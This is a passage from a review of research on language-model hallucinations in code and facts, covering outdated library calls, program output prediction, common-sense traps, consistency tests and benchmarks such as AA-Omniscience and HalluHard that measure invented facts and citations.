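This would also help explain why the rate barely changed with model size or with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, since good and bad models alike would write correct code that the test misreads. Zheng and colleagues suggest that size made little difference because the models saw too little Rust code in training. They acknowledge that their method can produce false positives but do not estimate how many.

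Rust downloads a crate only if the developer lists it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`, so even a truly invented crate name in a program does not cause a download by itself. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a measure of confusion about names rather than exposure to attacks.

### Classifying code hallucinations

An early taxonomy by Fang Liu and colleagues, as summarized by Zheng and colleagues, classifies these errors by whether the generated code conflicts with the user's request, the surrounding code or facts about programming. A later system, CodeHalu, classifies them by what goes wrong when the code runs, such as a failure involving names, resources or logic.

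Dasu and colleagues classify each hallucination in three ways:

- **The kind of truth it violates.** Some claims could never be true, such as a method that compresses every possible file. Others are false only at present, such as the existence of a package that someone could publish tomorrow.
- **Where it would come to light.** The code may not follow the rules of the language, it may refer to something that doesn't exist, or it may run and be false only in its comments or explanation.
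- **How the model behaves.** In 66% of the hallucinations, the model presented the code without any warning. In 19%, it said that something might be wrong and wrote the code anyway. In most of the rest, it quietly solved a different problem.

The last of these classifications is the least reliable, because the automatic judge and a human agreed on the behavior in only 67% of cases.

Registry checks miss some of the hallucinations in this taxonomy. In 18% of those involving fictional packages, functions and similar items, the code would run because the model wrote ordinary working code and claimed that it used the fictional item.

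None of these taxonomies has a separate category for calls that were correct in an earlier release of a library. To identify such calls, researchers need a record of what each release contained.

### Calls from another version

Developers rename functions, replace arguments and remove features between releases, but a model's training text mixes code from many releases, often without indicating which one a program uses. The old form of a call may also appear in years of tutorials and projects, while the new form appears in only a few places.

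Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example with Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to draw a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are distributed, with version 0.13.0 and a specified amount of smoothing. GPT-4o-mini wrote:

```
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

The argument `bw` was real but had been deprecated by that version, which uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. A test that only checks whether `bw` ever existed would miss the error.

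Models often write deprecated calls. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chong Wang and others that found deprecated calls at rates of 25–38% across eight Python libraries. Whether such a call counts as an error depends on the test, because many deprecated functions still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) reports a strict score that accepts only current functions and a lenient score that also accepts deprecated functions that still run. On a set of tasks where both kinds of function were available, one specially adapted model scored 26.8% under the strict rule and 31.7% under the lenient one.

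The first version of the benchmark, *GitChameleon* (2024), had 116 problems from 11 libraries. Each problem specifies a library version, and a test runs the model's code with that version installed. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of them with ten attempts at each. The 2025 version expanded the set to 328 problems from 26 libraries, and the best models solved 48–51%. Misra and colleagues chose releases from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models could have seen in training, so a lack of recent data does not explain the low scores.

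These scores do not isolate version errors, because a model can also fail a problem through faulty logic. When the researchers showed the models an error message from a simple test and let them try again, GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 63.4%.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured version knowledge more directly. It recorded which functions and arguments existed in 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for scientific computing and machine learning. The models had to fill in missing calls, name functions from descriptions and list functions' arguments. The table shows their average scores out of 100 for functions that stayed the same across these releases and for functions that developers added, removed or changed.

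| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap tended to grow toward the most recent releases. Qwen3.5 models of three sizes showed the same pattern, with the larger ones scoring higher overall. The models answered without tools or time to reason, and stronger models have come out since. In a further test on PyTorch, extended reasoning raised the scores of three models, but the gap still widened at the same rate from release to release.

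Cipollone and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 10–20 points when they added a description of the missing function, but not its name, to a piece of code. Also stating the library version brought no further gain. It changed some of the models' answers, but the new answers were no more accurate overall. The models seem to have learned what many functions do, but not reliably which release each form of a function belongs to.

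The record of releases also lets the researchers separate three kinds of wrong answer: names that never existed in the library, names that exist only in another release, and names that exist in the right release but aren't the expected answer. For function names, the models almost never gave a name from another release. Most of their errors were real functions other than the expected one, and some were invented names. The scoring accepts only one name, so a few of the "wrong" functions might also have worked.

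Version errors were much more common in arguments. When the models had to list a function's arguments from memory, generally 6–14% of their answers belonged to another release, and 7–42% appeared in no release the researchers examined. The 7–42% may include some valid arguments, because some functions accept arguments that their definitions do not list.

An agent that can look things up may still make these errors. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent consults the documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If it uses an older approach that still runs, no error message prompts it to search.

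Describing a library change in the prompt does not always solve the problem either. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and described each one to 11 mostly small, older models. With only a short description, the models tried to use the new form in 75% of their programs, and about 43% of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Among the programs that did not adopt the change, 16% still used the old call.

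## Tests of program behaviour and common sense

A package registry can confirm that a name exists, but not what a program does with it. A model can describe code wrongly even when every function in it is real and current. Take this short Python example:

```
def add(x, items=[]):
    items.append(x)
    return items

add(1)
add(2)
```

The function appends a value to a list and returns the list. If the caller does not supply a list, `items` defaults to an empty one. The first call returns `[1]`. The second returns `[1, 2]`, rather than the `[2]` a reader would naturally expect, because Python creates the default list only once, when it runs the `def` line.

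| Step | Default list afterward | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| Python runs the `def` line | `[]` | none |
| `add(1)` | `[1]` | `[1]` |
| `add(2)` | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` |

The answer `[2]` fits what such code usually does. A default such as `count=0` starts afresh at every call because a function cannot change the number 0 itself, and a programmer who writes `items=[]` almost always wants a new list each time. Tracing the code step by step gives the right answer only if the reader knows when Python creates the list. A model can therefore fail because it has not learned this rule, or has learned it but does not apply it.

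Python programmers know this trap well, so a model could also give the right answer from memory. The sequence `add(1)`, `add(2, [])`, `add(3)` is a better test because it is less familiar. The second call passes its own list, so the third returns `[1, 3]`. A model that has learned only that the default list keeps growing might answer `[1, 2, 3]`.

Researchers who study output prediction don't let models run the code, since that would reveal the answer. They want to know what a model can work out from the code alone.

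### Predicting output, with and without written reasoning

In 2021, even large models were poor at predicting a program's output. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked a model with 137 billion parameters what short Python programs would return for a given input. In some versions of the task, they replaced the code with a description of the program's purpose, or added two examples of its inputs and outputs.

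| What the model received besides the input | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Code | 16.4% |
| Description | 17.6% |
| Two examples | 27.2% |
| Code and two examples | 28.8% |

Although the code fully determines the output, the model did no better when given the code than when given a description. Adding the code to the examples raised accuracy by less than two points. The model was apparently predicting the output from what the program seemed to be for.

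The models made a related mistake when they wrote programs. A model was asked for a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. It wrote one that finds the largest digit in the list, which is a more common exercise with nearly the same wording.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test, built from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A language model wrote the functions, and the researchers kept those that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without taking notes. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered at once and about 82% when it first wrote out its reasoning. A model that answers at once has to work out most of the result before it writes the first token. If it writes the steps first, it can use each intermediate value in the text to produce later tokens. Weaker models gained less, and on many problems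 they were right only when they answered directly.

Written reasoning did not remove the pull of the usual case. GPT-4 failed all ten attempts at this problem:

```
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)

f('hymi', 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf')
```

Python's `removeprefix` removes a second text from the start of a first, if the first starts with it. Here the first text, `'hymi'`, is shorter than the second, so the function returns it unchanged. GPT-4 answered `'fulhxhzpnyihyf'`, which would be correct if the arguments were swapped. Gu and colleagues suspect that the variable name `prefix` misled the model.

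The CRUXEval paper also found that writing code and predicting what it does are partly separate skills. Developers made WizardCoder 34B by training an existing model further on examples from stronger models. It solved 73.2% of the problems in a popular code-writing test, compared with 53.7% for the original model, but was not significantly better on CRUXEval.

### Training on execution traces

Ordinary training text contains a lot of code but seldom shows what happens when the code runs. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) ran more than 120 million Python functions, saved the values of the local variables after each line, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict these traces. For the `add` example, a trace would show the contents of `items` before and after each `append`.

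In a comparison of smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, adding the traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions, which test prediction of what short functions do, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The same change did not improve software repair, as the share of real software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

The final 32-billion-parameter model reached 94.3% on CRUXEval when it reasoned in words, 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace, and 66.6% when it answered directly. Short functions like those in CRUXEval are therefore nearly a solved problem for models that reason first.

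*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the errors that remained. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. To find out why, Rahmani wrote programs that apply five simple functions in a row. The model got all 70 programs right when the data were numbers, lists or other non-text types, but only 25% right when the data were strings. It was right about 95% of the time on single string functions, so if errors at each step were independent, it should have got about 79% of the five-step string programs right.

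Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization. The characters `-.` form a single token on their own, but the tokenizer divides them differently inside `a-.-.b`, so the model has trouble finding the separator where it should split the text. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is hard for a similar reason.

Long runs caused a different error. In programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, the model's accuracy collapsed after 64 steps. It usually wrote down a next command that did not match the program, which made every later value wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands at each step, the model applied them well enough to get 90% of the final values right after 128 steps.

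### Longer programs in 2026

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers much longer runs. It uses 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. For each case, models had to predict the final output for two inputs, one that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. They also had to give the values of several variables at one point inside a loop and again just after it. In one case, the short run goes through the loop 5 times and the long run 1,002 times.

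The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with missing responses counted as wrong.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

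Reasoning made a larger difference than the choice between these two models. Longer runs were harder, but length may not be the only cause, since the longer inputs also changed the numbers and the paths through the code. The questions about variables were harder partly because a model had to get several values right at once. Some programs were too hard for nearly every model. Of 120 questions about one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 correctly and the other models answered none. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

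A model may predict a program's output correctly without following its steps, by recognizing a familiar algorithm or finding a formula that skips the loop. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes gave the correct final output while getting the intermediate values wrong. Accuracy also varied considerably between programs that do the same thing but are written differently, which should not happen if a model works only from what the code does. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) adds that models may have seen the test programs in training, and proposes a second task that requires the model to change the input so that the program behaves in a specified new way.

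### Familiar problems with a changed detail

Common-sense questions have the same problem, because a model may have learned the usual answer to a common question. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a review of reasoning tests, counts a test as solved once a model scores above 80%. Most of the solved tests cover common sense and logic, mathematics, general knowledge, or reading comprehension. But scores often drop when researchers introduce a new test of the same ability, either because the new test is harder or because the old questions had leaked into the training data.

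Slightly altering a known problem is one way to tell these explanations apart. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that models' scores varied from version to version. They also added irrelevant details. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small ones from the total. These models could add and subtract, so the error was in choosing which operations the problem required. The results come from 2024 models and are a poor guide to current ones.

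*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, tested whether models can apply concepts they can define. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and about 94% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

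Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because someone who answers a few key questions correctly has usually grasped the concept. If models can answer those questions correctly and then fail in ways that people would not, passing the exam is much weaker evidence that they understand the concept. The researchers call this pattern "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

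The reported failure rate for classification was 55%, but the researchers scaled it so that random guessing scores 100%. With two possible answers, this means about 27% of the answers were wrong. The argument also depends on people rarely defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it, but students who have memorized a definition often do this. Some tasks require more than understanding the concept. Finding a rhyme, for example, depends on how words sound, which a model has to infer from tokens. Still, the results show that a correct definition is weak evidence of correct use, at least for these models, most of which answered without extended reasoning.

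### Knowing a fact and using it

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a test designed to separate missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has but does not use. In the first part, a model reads a short biography that fits two similar scientists, then a fact that rules out one of them, and has to choose between the two names. For example, if the names are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, the answer must be Fermi.

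The researchers also asked two questions about the decisive fact, one for each scientist. If a model answers both correctly but still chooses the wrong name, it probably had the knowledge it needed. The table shows the results on 2,925 biographies for models without web search or other tools.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong choices | Wrong choices with both facts known | Wrong choices with neither fact known |
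|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 36.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 53.0% | 2.7% |

The last two columns are shares of the wrong choices. In six of the eight settings, the model had learned both facts in more than half of the cases it got wrong. In the other errors, the model had learned only one of the two facts. These made up about 59% of the errors for Claude with high reasoning, so missing knowledge also mattered. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped write the questions.

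When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings and had an error rate of 3.4% in the worst. The models could compare the facts when the prompt included them, but they often failed to recall the relevant fact while choosing between two names.

The second part of TrapQA consists of 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contains the decisive detail. The best-known question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Another question describes a mechanic waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek, without reasoning, in 36.4%. These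 are mostly failures of inference, since a model needs little beyond the prompt and basic knowledge, such as that a mechanic cannot inspect a tractor that isn't there.

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by how often associations occur in training text. In simplified form, their theorem is

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_r}\cdot\frac{a_w}{a_r}$$

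Here π is how common an association is in the training text, *a* is how reliably the model gives the matching answer once it follows that association, and the subscripts stand for wrong and right. Suppose text linking short distances with walking is 20 times as common as text linking car washes with bringing a car. If *a* is the same for both, the model is at least about 20 times as likely to recommend walking as driving.

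This result depends on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations. A model that ignores context in this way will always follow the more common one. Hu and colleagues expect the assumption to hold only when the two cues rarely appear together in training text, and they could not measure how often this happens for commercial models. They did test whether models simply prefer famous scientists, but all the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The explanation may still be right for particular associations, such as between a person and a prize, but the experiment does not establish it.

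### Getting easy questions right every time

A model can have the facts and reason correctly on one attempt, yet fail on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or sorting a short list. Each set of four questions tests the same skill with different details. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

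The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a set right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If *c* of the six recorded answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A question with five correct answers out of six scores 5/15, or one third. A set's score is the product of its four question scores, so one wrong answer among the 24 recorded lowers it from 100% to 33%. The table gives the results for the five best models.

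| Model | Single try, all questions | Whole sets right | Mathematics and symbols, whole sets | Vision, whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

These models are right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they average only 86% on whole sets. The sets include the kind of changes that lowered scores in *GSM-Symbolic*. In mathematics and symbol manipulation, the best models now handle such changes with little trouble.

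Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the gap comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, rather than from inconsistency. In an extreme case, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% every time, so it mostly failed on the same few questions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was much less consistent, with corresponding figures of 89.4% and 76.3%. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong and made few errors on the other three.

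Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the test is not a sample of everyday questions. However, nearly all of the models they tested came out after the questions were written. Individuals working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each set. The researchers did not measure how consistent people are over repeated attempts.

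About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction or a wrong count. A model that misreads a picture may answer wrongly even if it knows the relevant facts and reasons correctly, so extra reasoning helped much less with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on whole sets rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

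In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Recommending a walk to the car wash is the same kind of error. Such errors persist in 2026, though these models seldom make them. Other errors occurred in simple text procedures, and the smallest models made nearly all of them. In 42 of these 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

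## Factual accuracy across model releases

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* require little knowledge. To find out whether newer models invent fewer facts, testers have to ask for facts that many models can't supply, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has done this since November 2025.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

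Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the company's test of factual knowledge. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, one of them software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, gives three numbers for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.
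- The hallucination rate is the share of the questions *not* answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer. On the rest, it abstained or gave a partial answer.
- The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was reported to have answered 57% of questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. It abstained or answered partially on the remaining 6% or so.

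Reports often misstate this denominator. The news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, but under that definition, correct and wrong answers would add up to 142% of all answers.

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so a model that knows little can still have a low rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can also have a high rate but make few errors. If it knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly at the rest, its rate is 100%, but it is wrong only 10% of the time.

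### From late 2025 to November 2026

When the index launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude models led the index because they guessed less. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once without tools. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but dropping the easiest questions should have made the test harder.

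The first figures for version 1.1 in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others. The values marked "about" are too, but they also use the models' index scores. The last column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted |
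|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.0 | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 | 67% | about 73% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The best models of late 2026 recall somewhat more facts than those of a year earlier, but the larger change is that they guess less often. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 5% wrongly and a similar share correctly, on a version of the test that was probably harder. This is further evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain.

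Other companies have not gone as far. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% on version 1.1, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. For every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. The index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so Carbon scores higher, with 54 points to 48 for Opus 5.5.

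Smaller updates have helped too. In September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) that accuracy rose by 8 points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These rankings measure how many questions the models answer correctly, not how often they guess.

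In a November press article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Carbon on the same test, but Artificial Analysis had published 11% for Carbon two weeks earlier. The lower figure probably belongs to Argon. Voss calls it the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, which fits Argon's rate of 4% and accuracy of 48%.

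### Longer answers with citations

Short questions with one correct answer are easy to grade, but people often ask for detailed explanations. Models already do well on these when the subject is well documented. Fan and colleagues note that, without searching the web, GPT-5 models hallucinated on only about 1% of claims in LongFact, an older test of long answers. They designed HalluHard, released in February 2026, to be harder.

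HalluHard has 950 seed questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. The coding questions cover Python and three less common languages, Scala, R and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, which computers in a cluster use to pass updates to each other.

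After the model's first answer, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Each question tells the model to cite sources for its factual claims. For the three fields other than coding, Fan and colleagues check the answers as follows:

1. A language model breaks each response into separate claims with their sources, and the researchers sample five of them.
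2. The checking program searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs.
3. It decides whether the cited source exists and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

Two human annotators labeled more than 120 claims about research papers. The program's labels matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% on whether it supported the claim. Differences of a few points between models may therefore not reflect real differences in accuracy.

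For coding, GPT-5-mini checks the whole response using web search. It marks the response as hallucinated if the response includes a command to install a nonexistent package, imports something that doesn't exist, calls a nonexistent function, or calls a function with an invented argument. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims for the first three fields and the percentage of hallucinated responses for coding.

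| Model | Law | Research papers | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
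| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

On questions about research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a source that failed the existence check for 38.6% of its claims and a source that did not support the claim for 83.9%. These very high rates do not mean that most of the claims were false. With web search, Claude's rates fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning also cited far fewer nonexistent sources when it could search, but half of its claims still lacked support. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they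 found.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer came up again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the fields that required citations. They fell in coding, probably because the follow-up questions dealt with narrower problems, such as fixing one function.

### Errors in the code

In coding, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest error rate without web search, at 25.7% of responses. GPT-5.2 improved considerably on GPT-5, which had come out only months earlier. Web search halved the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, to 15.8%. Opus's rate was about three points higher with search, but that difference could be due to chance.

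These rates are far above the 2–3% of responses in which Churilov found an invented package. HalluHard also counts invented functions and arguments, and its questions cover unusual libraries in less common languages.

Wrong function calls were more common than wrong imports or installation commands. Fan and colleagues suggest that library names appear all over the web, while details of how their functions behave appear mostly in documentation or source code. This fits the results of *LibEvoBench*, where models often listed arguments that a function did not have. But programs usually contain many more function calls than imports. A response with 3 imports and 20 calls is more likely to contain a wrong call than a wrong import, even if models are equally reliable on both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need error rates per call and per import.

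### Obscure facts and invented ones

High rates on HalluHard could mean that models make things up readily, or only that they remember obscure facts badly. To investigate, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some were about made-up artworks and research papers. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

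Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because an obscure paper, unlike an invented title, leaves some traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. This matches what Lindsey and colleagues saw inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the model's default refusal even when the model lacked the requested fact.

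The result seems to conflict with the fictional packages of Dasu and colleagues, which models accepted in up to 94% of requests. Several things differ:

- **The request.** A question about an invented painting asks for a fact, and "I don't know" is a natural reply. A request for code that uses a package takes its existence for granted and asks for something else. A model trained to be helpful can write the code without ever considering whether the package exists.
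- **The name.** With so many real packages on a registry such as npm, an invented name may seem as familiar as an obscure real one.
- **The models.** Fan and colleagues included leading commercial models such as GPT-5.2, while Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight ones.
- **The comparison.** Fan and colleagues compared invented items with obscure real ones. Dasu and colleagues did not test obscure real packages, on which models might have done just as badly.

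The kind of request probably matters most, but nobody has tested this directly. A researcher could ask a model whether a fictional package exists and, in a separate conversation, ask the same model for code that uses it. Spracklen and colleagues came close to this by showing models the package names they had previously invented, and most models identified most of the names as invalid.

### Model size and reasoning effort

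Larger models within a family generally hallucinate less. In HalluHard, the hallucination rate for coding fell from 71.0% for GPT-5-nano to 50.3% for GPT-5, and from 62.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 25.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of references that named a real paper with a working identifier rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion.

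Size mostly affects how much a model knows, and a model of any size can abstain. MiniCPM5-1B had a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than every leading model. HalluHard rewards abstention less than AA-Omniscience does, because it asks for long answers and counts only the claims a model makes. That may be why size seems to matter more on HalluHard.

Turning reasoning on usually helps, but more of it does not always help further. The following rates are for the legal questions in HalluHard.

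| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 gained most of its improvement at the lowest reasoning setting. Extra effort also made answers longer and more detailed, which creates more opportunities for error. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with no reasoning and 920 at high effort. For DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning made almost no difference in three fields and raised the error rate in coding. On the short questions about obscure and invented things, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often and DeepSeek-V3.2 less often.

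On AA-Omniscience, which mainly tests stored knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up.

### Are fabricated references disappearing?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. For *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They found that these models rarely fabricated citations, though some models still do.

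Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Of the findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. The expired findings included fabricated citations.

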